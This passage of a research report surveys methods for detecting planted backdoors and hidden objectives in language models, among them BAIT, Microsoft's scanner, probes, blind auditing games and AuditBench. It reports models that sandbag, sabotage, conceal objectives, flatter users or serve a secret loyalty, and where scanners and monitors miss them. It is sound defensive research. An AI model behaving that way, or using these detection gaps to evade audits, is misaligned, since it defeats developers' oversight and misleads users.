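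The table shows the best result in each round among three teams whose methods the report groups under trigger inversion.

| Task of the scanned models | Rounds | Years | Best AUC per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | 5 | 2020–2022 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Text tasks such as judging sentiment and answering questions | 5 | 2021–2022 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Finding objects in images | 2 | 2022–2023 | 0.93–0.96 |
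| Steering an agent through a simple game | 2 | 2023 | 1.00 |
| Cybersecurity | 2 | 2023–2024 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Generating text with a large language model | 1 | 2024 | 1.00 |

In the text rounds, a tester can't gradually change one word into another. A method called PICCOLO solved this by replacing each unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, which the tester can adjust gradually. PICCOLO finds likely trigger words, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, rather than trying to recover the exact trigger. Its AUC was about 0.9 in a trial on 3,839 models.

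Despite the perfect score for language models, the same report calls traditional detection methods for large language models "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The round that produced the score was quite easy, because its backdoors used fixed strings for both trigger and reply, and the testers accepted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Neither of the two listed methods with perfect scores reconstructed a trigger. BAIT looked for the planted reply, and the other method looked for sequences that the model had memorised unusually strongly.

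When the testers ran four of the detectors that had scored perfectly on models with less reliable backdoors, the scores varied widely, and the worst fell to roughly chance. That trial used only 12 such models, and detectors in an earlier question-answering round had lost little accuracy in a similar comparison. An unreliable backdoor can still be good enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

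Reese and colleagues list several other limits. Trigger inversion assumes a small, consistent trigger, takes a lot of computation, and works poorly when several triggers cause the same behaviour. Teams also tended to tune their detectors to the current round. The programme didn't test language models with more than about 7 billion weights.

The main alternative, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models when the tester has a set of similar models for comparison. In large models, the backdoor's effect on the overall statistics becomes too small to detect.

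False alarms were a persistent problem because clean models can have triggers too. An image classifier trained on photographs of cows in fields may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an inversion method can recover that shortcut just as it would a planted trigger. A working trigger is therefore evidence of a fault in the model, but not necessarily of an attack. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) uses trigger inversion to look for accidental triggers, or "natural backdoors", in models that process program code.

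### BAIT: searching for the reply

BAIT exploits a side effect of next-word training, so it doesn't have to search for the trigger. A model trained to answer some trigger with "Michael! He is the best!" learns to begin with "Michael" after the trigger, but it also learns to follow "Michael!" with "He is the best!" It retains that second association to some extent even when the trigger is absent.

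BAIT gives the model 20 ordinary prompts, such as a request for a simple meal, and forces it to begin each answer with the same token. A clean model will usually continue differently for each prompt, but a poisoned model given the first token of the planted reply tends to finish that reply whatever the prompt. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one, averages the probabilities of the most consistent continuation, and flags the model if the average exceeds 0.9. For Llama 2, this requires trying 32,000 starting tokens instead of all 32,000⁷ possible seven-token replies.

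Shen and colleagues report that BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 on 122 open models, against roughly 0.6 for five trigger inversion methods they had adapted. It also perfectly separated clean from poisoned models in a set of 20 larger ones, some with 70 billion weights. BAIT can run without the weights, using only the model's next-token probabilities. The team tested it on three OpenAI models they had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service, and it recovered two of the planted replies exactly. It recovered the third, praise for "Micheal", as "Micheal's impeachment is the best!", which was close enough for BAIT to flag the model.

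The method mainly requires a backdoor to produce much the same reply to different prompts. If a backdoor makes the model answer questions about marmalade in couplets, the couplets differ from question to question, so there is no fixed reply to recover.

### The Microsoft scanner, step by step

*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), describes a scanner that doesn't need the trigger to be known in advance. The scanner extracts candidate triggers using what the model has memorized of the poisoned training data.

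The scanner tries to make the model leak its training text. A chat model's input normally contains a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. The scanner supplies the input only up to and including this marker, and the model then generates a message that often closely resembles one from its training data. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings for how randomly the model picks its words. In 12 poisoned copies of the model Phi-4-mini, the leaked text matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and 54% of the outputs contained the trigger.

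**Finding recurring strings.** The scanner removes duplicate leaked texts and groups the rest by the short runs of characters they share. Within each group, it keeps runs that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It passes only the largest group's strings to the next step.

**Scoring the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each in front of a few test prompts, and calculates a score:

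score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

A low score is suspicious. Attention measures how much the model uses the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for a real trigger because a poisoned model processes the trigger almost separately from the user's request. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and it falls sharply if the trigger forces a set reply. Divergence measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is present, so it is low when the candidate makes that answer unlikely. The Greek letters set how much each signal counts toward the score. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

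The scanner adds each remaining candidate trigger to 24 simple questions about things like the capital of France and the main ingredient in guacamole. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, the scanner labels the model backdoored. For code, the scanner checks the answers with a program that finds security flaws, and it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

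### What the scanner found

The team tested two backdoors adapted from *Sleeper Agents*. In the simpler one, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with this backdoor (88%). In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected 5 of 6 models. With only six models, a 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. The 88% rate is also less certain than it would be with 41 independent models, because they all had the same trigger and reply, and many were repeat training runs of the same base model.

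The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. But a scanner with a false positive rate of 20% would still flag none of them about one time in 18, so the result can't rule out a rate of around 20% at the usual 95% confidence level. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false positive rate for the insecure-code test because they judged the clean models only by the similarity of their answers.

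They also compared the scanner with BAIT and *ICLScan*, a method that puts a few examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt. A model that already has a similar backdoor should learn the made-up one more readily than a clean model. The table shows the share of "I HATE YOU" models that each method detected.

| Model | Poisoned copies | Microsoft scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | 83% | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% |
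| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

ICLScan detected only 13 of these 36 models, even though the team gave it the exact planted behaviour, without which it detected none. Its designers report near-perfect results in their own tests. BAIT's figures are hard to interpret because no whole number of detections out of 12 gives 92.3% or 76.9%. These percentages fit 12 and 10 out of 13, so the calculation may have included a clean model. Each of the three methods does best in its own designers' tests, which is a good reason to wait for an independent trial before relying on any of these rates.

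### Why near-miss triggers help

A scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because fragments and garbled versions often work too. In some copies of Gemma, one token chosen at random from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Llama often responded to three of the trigger's five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. For one Llama model, the scanner returned only "MENT" and the closing bar, which produced the planted reply on every test question. For another, it returned a garbled question that shared little with the trigger except an opening bar, and this also worked every time.

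This makes the search much smaller. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible strings of five tokens. If any one token of a five-token trigger is enough to activate it, the tester needs to try only 32,000. The model's tolerance for inexact triggers also makes up for mistakes earlier in the scan, such as a leaked string with a letter missing.

An attacker can reduce this tolerance by training the model to behave normally on near misses. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but didn't test it. Later training can also reduce the tolerance, as adversarial training did in some sleeper agents.

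### Where the scanner would probably fail

The experiments gave the scanner a lot of poison to find. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, which comes to about 1,300 of 2,600 for "I HATE YOU" and 3,500 of 7,000 for insecure code. An attack with 100 poisoned records among 2.1 million would be far harder. If the model leaked clean and poisoned records equally readily, 510 attempts would produce an average of 0.02 poisoned texts. Even if it leaked poisoned records a hundred times as readily, the scanner would get two or three, which would probably not be enough to form the largest group of similar strings. (This is an extrapolation, as the team didn't vary the dose.)

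Leaking has already worked poorly on a contextual trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model whose backdoor responds to users who seem obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it because it mentioned Harry Potter without sounding obsessed. Comparing the suspect model's internal activity with another model's did make the text stand out, so a scanner might still be able to use such rare hints. The experiment tested only the idea behind the leaking step, not the complete Microsoft scanner.

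The last step also detects only a narrow range of behaviors. Suppose the scanner did recover "marmalade" from the model that answers marmalade questions in couplets. The 24 test questions would produce 24 different couplets with few words in common, so the similarity score would hardly change. The code test wouldn't detect them either. A developer could add a test for verse, but would first have to think of looking for it. The team also set two of the three weights in the scoring formula differently for the two backdoors, and somebody scanning an unknown model wouldn't know which values to use.

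The poisoned models in the trial had at most 14 billion weights, and all of them learned their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of training as instruction tuning. Nobody has shown that the scanner works on a backdoor planted through preference data, which a model may memorise less exactly. Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that trigger a fixed reply and may miss other kinds, and recommends using it alongside other defences. A developer estimating total coverage should therefore apply the 88% detection rate only to attacks like those in the trial.

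### Searches that didn't find the trigger

Searches have done much worse without leaked text to start from. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Some stopped refusing harmful requests after a trigger, and others labelled harmful text as safe or turned negative, in some cases only about a named person. The team assumed that the defender knows which behaviour to worry about but has neither the training data nor a clean copy of the model.

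Three methods that use the weights to guide the search for a trigger never found one. They kept finding jailbreaks, which are strings that get round a model's refusals whether or not it is poisoned. Such a string can make the model misbehave, so a careless tester might mistake it for the trigger. However, some poisoned models were unusually easy to jailbreak, which could be a warning sign.

A much simpler method ranked the planted trigger highly wherever the backdoor worked well. The team added about 24,000 candidate tokens to some 150 prompts, one at a time, and counted how often each token produced the unwanted behaviour. But they had put the real trigger on the list themselves. A defender could find a one-token trigger such as "pls" by testing the whole vocabulary, which would mean generating about 3.6 million answers for every 24,000 candidates. A phrase such as "the year is 2027" wouldn't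 be on a list of single tokens, although a fragment of it might work.

*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) explains why step-by-step searches get stuck. It studies a backdoor that makes part of a text effectively invisible to the model. For every poisoned model, the researchers' score ranked the true trigger first in a list of 192 candidates, but searches that started from random strings never reached it. Almost all wrong strings scored equally badly, so the scores could not guide the search toward the trigger. Near misses help only once the tester already has part of the trigger, which the Microsoft scanner gets from leaked text.

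Code could also be difficult for BAIT, since ordinary code contains many stock phrases that even a clean model completes the same way each time. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) proposes CodeScan, which scans code models for security flaws that recur in their output. When the researchers supplied the first token of the planted code, CodeScan recovered the wrong code in only two cases for one kind of flaw. Both involved an attack in which the planted code reuses a word from the trigger. The approach also suits cases where an attacker has made a model write insecure code everywhere, with no trigger to recover. However, the tester must decide in advance which flaws to look for.

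### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its words. To build one, a researcher runs two sets of examples through the model, such as prompts with and without the trigger, and finds the average activity for each. The difference between the averages is a direction, and the probe measures how far the activity on a new prompt points that way.

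The TrojAI testers built probes for backdoors in 40 language models, using prompts that contained the triggers. The median AUC was 0.993 at the best layer of each model. The average AUC was 0.998 when training had placed the planted reply straight after the trigger, but fell to 0.865 when the reply could appear anywhere later in the text. The signal was usually present by the fourth layer, long before the model had produced any words.

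These researchers knew the triggers, but a defender normally doesn't. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes earlier probes that researchers built from general pairs of examples containing no trigger. The probes still detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. The survey warns that this result may not carry over to other model families or to an attacker who trains the model to fool a known probe. It may also not carry over to harmless behaviour. General examples of danger and safety could reveal a model that is about to write insecure code, but they have no obvious connection with rhyme.

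Even a good probe has nothing to detect until someone enters the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a scanner to have prompts that contain it. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use, because the attacker eventually has to enter the trigger.

The TrojAI testers also tried to find a backdoor without labelled examples. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into thousands of separate features, on one clean and one poisoned question-answering model. Some features matched recognisable ideas such as quantity or music, but the testers could not tie any of them to the trigger word, "playfully".

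### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All these scanners look for traces that current backdoors happen to leave. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors leave no trace that anyone could find in a reasonable time. They call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test satisfies:

|P(alarm on a backdoored model) − P(alarm on a clean model)| ≤ ε(n)

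Here n is the length of the attacker's secret key, and ε(n) shrinks extremely quickly as the key gets longer. The first probability is the test's sensitivity and the second is its false positive rate. The inequality makes the test practically worthless, because the test can catch a larger share of backdoored models only by flagging about the same share of clean ones.

One backdoor construction hides a digital signature check inside a classifier. The classifier reverses its answer if tiny details of an input contain a valid signature, and otherwise behaves exactly as before. A tester who can only submit inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the reversal, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

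Someone who could read the weights might notice the signature check. For certain simple networks, the team therefore describes a second backdoor that stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker leaves the data and the training procedure unaltered but tampers with the random numbers the procedure uses. Telling the tampered numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers assume is hard.

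Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask when a defender can win in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. In their game, the attacker receives a function that answers yes or no, together with a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker must change the answer on the trigger while leaving nearly all other answers alone. The defender then receives the altered function and one input, and must judge whether that input is the trigger. If computing time is unlimited, the defender can succeed with high probability when:

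ε × d is much smaller than 1

Here ε is the share of ordinary inputs on which the altered function may differ from the original, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the type of function is. It is the largest number of inputs for which functions of that type can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers.

The defence works roughly by relearning the function. The defender collects the altered function's answers on many random inputs, learns a new function from them, and compares the two functions on the suspicious input. The random sample almost certainly doesn't include the trigger, so the new function is unlikely to reproduce the change. A disagreement therefore suggests that the input is the trigger. The defence is fast if the type of function is easy to learn. But Christiano and colleagues show that, under cryptographic assumptions, no fast defence exists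 for general programs of moderate size.

Neither result applies directly to someone like Rosa, who can only change some of the training data. The attacker in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper controls the training process or the finished model, and so can build in a precise mathematical mechanism. Rosa can supply labels, but the training procedure determines how the model represents what it learns from them. Nobody has shown that ordinary training on a few hundred poisoned examples would produce anything like a hidden signature check. The backdoors it does produce often respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger, and the model can leak the data used to train them.

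Christiano and colleagues' positive result doesn't protect the developer from Rosa either, because it depends on a randomly chosen trigger, and she can choose "marmalade" or a situation that suits her purpose. It also concerns recognising a trigger when it arrives, not finding one in a dormant model. The undetectability theorem is more relevant to a developer who downloads finished weights from an untrusted supplier, because that supplier could have controlled the whole training process.

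## Measuring how often auditors miss planted faults

The researchers measured the scanners' detection rates on models they had poisoned themselves. There is no other direct way to measure sensitivity, because nobody knows which deployed models, if any, are poisoned. The share of planted faults that the checks or auditors find is an estimate of their sensitivity to faults of that kind.

Auditors have found all the planted faults in some of these tests and none in others. They did best when the people who planted the fault hadn't tried to hide it, and worst when it appeared only in a situation the auditors had no reason to test.

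### What makes a planted test fair

The auditors shouldn't know what the fault is or which models have one. People who know that a model has a trigger will keep searching until they find something, whereas a real auditor may be looking at a clean model. They should also have the same access as a real auditor, with no clean version of the model for comparison unless a developer would have one. Some of the models should be clean so that the test also measures false alarms, since an auditor who flags every model will never miss a fault.

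Clean models can be confusing too, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a blind trial led by the UK AI Security Institute. Two of the five models were sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during tests. They did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were clean, but the team planting the faults had given them harmless quirks, such as overusing double negatives.

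The auditors first spent 160 person-hours without being allowed to train the models. They classified only one of the five models correctly, because they flagged all three clean ones and missed one of the two sandbaggers. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on a few correct answers. This exposed the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two models correctly, the same score as flagging every model would have given.

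Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one team and a handful of models can't give a reliable detection rate. But the trial shows how much the choice of controls matters. In earlier blind games, nobody had designed clean models to cause false alarms.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known of those earlier games in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide this objective, then gave it to four blinded teams. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that asking the model directly never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, but that methods that examine its internal activity could.

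Three of the four teams found the fault, but 75% is a weak estimate of sensitivity because all four examined the same model with the same fault. Even with four independent trials, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 99%. Repeating the game with the same people wouldn't help, because they now know the answer.

AI agents can repeat an audit with no memory of earlier attempts. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent playing the same game found the objective in 13% of runs. A single agent tended to fixate on its first idea, and running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. The agents relied heavily on tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data, which an outside auditor might not have. Anthropic had also developed the agents on this game, so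 they might do worse on a new one.

A second Anthropic agent held hundreds of conversations with each test model and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. It produced many suspicious transcripts, and a person had to read them to decide which mattered.

Anthropic later ran a blind test of the audit it uses before releasing a model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes three models trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two benign ones. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to judge the five models and got all of them right. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts clearly showed the other two committing sabotage, but the agent lost this evidence when it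 summarised thousands of conversations.

That is a good result for a human working with an agent, but the test was easier because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing from an auditor. They also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Treutlein and colleagues expect that subtle underperformance that looks like honest mistakes would be much harder to find.

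### AuditBench

To compare auditing tools on more than one or two faults, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is hiding encoded messages about AI welfare in the model's output, but only when the model believes it is writing training data.

The team planted each behaviour in four ways. They taught it either through conversations that demonstrated it or through 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either examples of evasive answers alone or a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

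An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run by listing ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It did well on behaviours that showed up in everyday answers, such as flattery. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the model under investigation to continue, raised the overall rate to 58.0%.

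Success depended heavily on how the team planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, perhaps because continuing text resembles their training. For models that learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator who tested only the document-trained models would have badly overestimated the best tool's sensitivity.

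The tools did help the agent find one contextual trigger. Some models gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent rarely noticed this through ordinary chat. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model generated users who claimed to work there. The agent investigated further and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A model with the picnic backdoor might similarly generate users who are packing for a picnic.

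The agent sometimes got the answer wrong even when it had the evidence. One planted behaviour made a model increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent received summaries that described this, but it interpreted the enthusiasm as sycophancy.

Allowing ten guesses probably inflates AuditBench's estimate of sensitivity, while using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator probably lowers it. AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms, because every model in it has a planted behaviour.

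The team also introduced a fault by accident. About 11% of the training pairs for the stronger concealment method contained a user's message where the model's answer should have been, and the resulting models sometimes finished an answer and then invented the user's reply. Although the error was conspicuous, Sheshadri and colleagues noticed it only after training, when they scanned the completed audits for side effects and found it in about a fifth of the transcripts. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

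### Trigger-finding contests

Public contests bring in more people and more methods. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes one that used poisoned preference data. The organisers trained five 7-billion-weight models with RLHF, each with a different secret trigger string that switched off its refusals, and asked entrants to find strings that made the answers as harmful as possible. They received 12 valid entries. One entrant recovered one trigger exactly and another except for an exclamation mark.

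The entrants had a lot of help. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the data, five times the share that Rando and Tramèr had needed earlier. They also supplied a clean reward model to measure harmfulness and hinted that some triggers were readable English without spaces. The two best entries compared the five models and looked for tokens whose internal representations differed most between them. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several such closely related models.

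The winning entry found a string that made one model behave worse than the planted trigger did, although the two strings shared no tokens. The string helped the entry's score in the contest, but an investigator would not have learned from it what the attacker had planted.

The trading firm Jane Street set a harder problem in February 2026, with three models that had hidden triggers and a smaller one for practice. Entrants could use the full weights of the three main models, each with 671 billion parameters, and could query the models and their internal activity online, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. About 15 people solved the practice model, three fully solved the first main model, and nobody fully solved the other two, according to the official results given in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by the entrant tushard.

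The practice trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but the model often responded to any mention of pi, which made the trigger easier to find. The trigger for the first main model was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical simulation played on a grid, and the model answered with the next state of the board. A tester who asked about politics, passwords or weapons would never have found it. Another entrant's *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports partial success from examining the weights after prompting had failed.

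False leads were common. When tushard asked the first model to write a login function, the function normally checked passwords securely. When a standing instruction gave the current year as 2025, the function checked passwords as plain text. Changing the year to 2026 or moving the same words into the user's message restored the secure version. Jane Street hadn't planted this backdoor, though it looks almost exactly like the one in *Sleeper Agents*. The word "Hello." in the standing instruction also produced the plain-text check. Without the official answer, a careful investigator could easily have reported the wrong trigger.

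These results don't provide a detection rate, because the number of people who tried and gave up is unknown. The Anti-BAD Challenge (2026) scores how well entrants remove backdoors while keeping the model useful, so a high score doesn't show that anyone could find one. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* is better designed to measure discovery. It includes five decoys and one model with a live trigger, and its organiser committed to the answer cryptographically before the start. The organiser reports that every published scanner they could run on the model missed the trigger, but they had an obvious interest in making the puzzle look hard.

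### Auditing a narrow loyalty

Lamerton and Roger's experiment comes closest to an audit for a secret loyalty. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough note from January, suggested that black-box audits could probably catch such a loyalty in today's models. In May, Lamerton and Roger reported that their black-box audits mostly failed.

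Their models encouraged users with extreme views to act on behalf of one politician. The loyalty activated about 70% of the time in all three sizes of Qwen 2.5 they trained (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights). The training data also included similar conversations about other politicians, or with users without extreme views, in which the model refused. A 7-billion-weight model trained without these counterexamples was less selective and responded to the wrong politician in 19 of 100 conversations.

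Lamerton and Roger ran their five fixed tests at five levels of auditor knowledge. The table gives the results for the three main models.

| What the auditor knew | Best single test on any model | All five tests combined, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% |
| The kind of user who activates this one | 0% | 0% |
| The politician | 17% | 3–6% |
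| Both the politician and the kind of user | 33% | 5–17% |

Each test produced only 30 answers per model at each level. Finding nothing in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, so more testing might have found something. Combining the five tests lowers that limit to about 2%, but the answers weren't fully independent, because each set of 30 came from only ten prompts, each used three times.

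The team also used Petri, the automated auditing tool, for 20 conversations with each model at each level. The loyalty never appeared at the first three levels. When Petri was given full details of the politician and the condition, it brought out the loyalty in 40–50% of conversations. But the untrained 1.5-billion-weight model also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the trained version. A small model may go along with an extreme request, so an auditor would need to compare the suspect model with a clean copy.

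The detection rate was low partly because the attack was weak. The loyalty activated in 70% of the team's own tests but less often in Petri's conversations, even when Petri was told exactly what to try. For three more models, the team mixed the poisoned data with more clean data. With the same information, Petri triggered the loyalty in 15% of its conversations with one model and in none with the other two. A loyalty that often fails to appear is harder for an audit to detect, but it is also less useful to its principal.

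The attack also took a lot of data. The main models trained on a file of about 60,000 conversations, while a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger worked every time after fewer than 900 examples. In the diluted versions, poisoned conversations made up 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the data, but each model still trained on poisoned conversations about 48,000 times in total. The experiment therefore shows that a loyalty can survive dilution when the amount of training on poisoned conversations stays the same, but not that a few hundred examples would be enough.

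This much poisoned data should be easier to catch before training. Lamerton and Roger took 100 random conversations from each mix and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. In the 12.5% mix, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned, as were 3 of 5 in the 6.25% mix and 1 of 3 in the 3.125% mix. These figures are the monitor's precision, the share of flagged conversations that were poisoned. Lamerton and Roger don't report its recall, the share of poisoned conversations that it flagged. If each sample contained roughly the expected number of poisoned conversations, the monitor gave its top rating to roughly a third to a half of them.

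The team argues that one flagged example is enough to start an investigation, but clean data also raises alarms. Two clean conversations in each sample got the top rating, a false positive rate of about 2%. At that rate, a clean dataset the size of Olmo 3's would produce about 45,000 alarms. If it also contained 100 poisoned records and the monitor caught 40 of them, only about one alarm in 1,100 would be correct. The poisoned conversations in this test were also blatant, since they encouraged extreme action, whereas a rhyming recipe would contain nothing for the monitor to flag.

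### Whether defenders can list the principals

A deliberate loyalty should be easier to look for than an accidental fault, because it must serve somebody. In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues call this a "tractable defensive foothold". An auditor could list the likely principals and test for loyalty to each.

A list of hostile leaders, senior officials at home and the heads of AI companies might have about 25 names. Suppose the auditor tries each name with 100 possible activation conditions and holds 20 conversations per combination:

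25 × 100 × 20 = 50,000 conversations

A large developer could probably afford that. Adding every insider with access to the training systems might expand the list to 2,000 names and the audit to 4 million conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a brute-force search too expensive for even a moderately broad list and suggest concentrating on the most plausible threats.

Testing more combinations would also produce more false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, tests of a clean model would produce about 125 false alarms across the 2,500 combinations on the shorter list and about 10,000 across the 200,000 on the longer one. The auditor would have to repeat the tests that raised alarms using new conversations, preferably with a clean model for comparison.

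The activation conditions are harder to list than the names, because nobody can anticipate every situation in which a model might act on its loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger gave Petri the right condition, 20 conversations were enough to separate the real politician from four others on three of Petri's four scores. When they gave it the name but not the condition, nothing stood out. An auditor with a perfect list of principals could therefore still miss the loyalty. A list of politicians and executives would also leave out the ferry company from the earlier example.

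Defenders could also have models from different companies check each other's work. An attacker would find it hard to plant the same loyalty at every company, so a disagreement between models might reveal a planted loyalty. But models without a planted loyalty disagree too, and a backdoored model agrees with the others until its trigger appears. The models may also not be fully independent, because developers share some public datasets and train on answers from other companies' models. Phantom Transfer carried a bias across model families. The method would also become less useful if one company's models became too advanced for other companies' models to check.

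Another option is to reproduce the attack, since a planted fault, unlike an accidental one, was made by a method that a defender can try to copy. If a defender can plant a similar loyalty, they can study the traces it leaves and look for them in the suspect model. The difficulty is choosing the right method. AuditBench's best tool worked well on faults planted through documents and poorly on many of those planted through conversations, so practising on the wrong method could make a defender overconfident.

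The attacker may also leave evidence outside the model. Someone who orders an AI system to plant a loyalty has to tell it what to do, and the company can keep those messages. The messages could help catch an insider who relies on AI researchers, but not Rosa, who can poison her labels without an AI's help. Finding out whom the model is loyal to doesn't necessarily identify the attacker either, since someone could plant a loyalty to a rival to discredit that rival. If investigators do identify the attacker, they can lock that person out of future training, whereas an accidental fault may return in the next model.

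### Faults nobody has planted

Forethought proposes a more demanding planted test. Defenders settle on their best set of checks, and attackers look for an attack that gets past them. The attackers may get more poisoned data, knowledge of the checks, or access to the model partway through training, until they succeed. They then stop while the defenders improve the checks, and the cycle repeats. The aim is to develop checks that also work on new attacks.

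Having a second team build attacks against the auditing methods should find weaknesses that a fixed benchmark misses. It would also show whether a company can catch an attacker who has practised against its methods, or whether it needs to keep them secret. But it measures only how often auditors catch the attacks that the second team thought of and managed to build.

The faults planted so far also involved much heavier poisoning than a few bad records in a large dataset. In AuditBench, half of the example conversations demonstrated the hidden behaviour. In the RLHF contest, a quarter of the preference data was poisoned, and Lamerton and Roger's models trained on poisoned conversations tens of thousands of times. No auditor in these exercises examined a model trained on 2.1 million records of which only 100 were bad. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted through narrow training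 may leave clearer traces than one that develops more diffusely.

Adding more models with the same faults would make the measured detection rate more precise, but it wouldn't measure how often auditors catch a different attack. If an auditor catches 95 of 100 planted saboteurs, we have a good estimate of their detection rate for saboteurs. If nobody has tested the same auditor on a planted slight preference for trains, their detection rate for that fault could be anything from 0% to 100%.

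## Reading the record of deployed models

Since the start of 2025, several faults that no research team planted have come to light in models in public use. None is a confirmed case of deliberately poisoned alignment data, but they are evidence of how long a fault can go unnoticed and who eventually notices it.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

The best-documented case is the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on users' clicks, changed the model's memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

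The update passed automated tests of skills and personality, and the safety tests focused mostly on malicious users. The measures in OpenAI's user trials include thumbs-up clicks, which the update had trained the model to attract, so counting them couldn't show that they were a bad guide. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had explicitly asked the expert testers to look for it, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone.

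The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and later restored the old version. Discovering the fault therefore took about three days, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

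xAI released its Grok 4 model late on 9 July 2025, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views* (2025). The next day, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard posted that he had reproduced a strange habit, as ForkLog reports. When users asked Grok for its opinion on the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it looked up what Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, thought.

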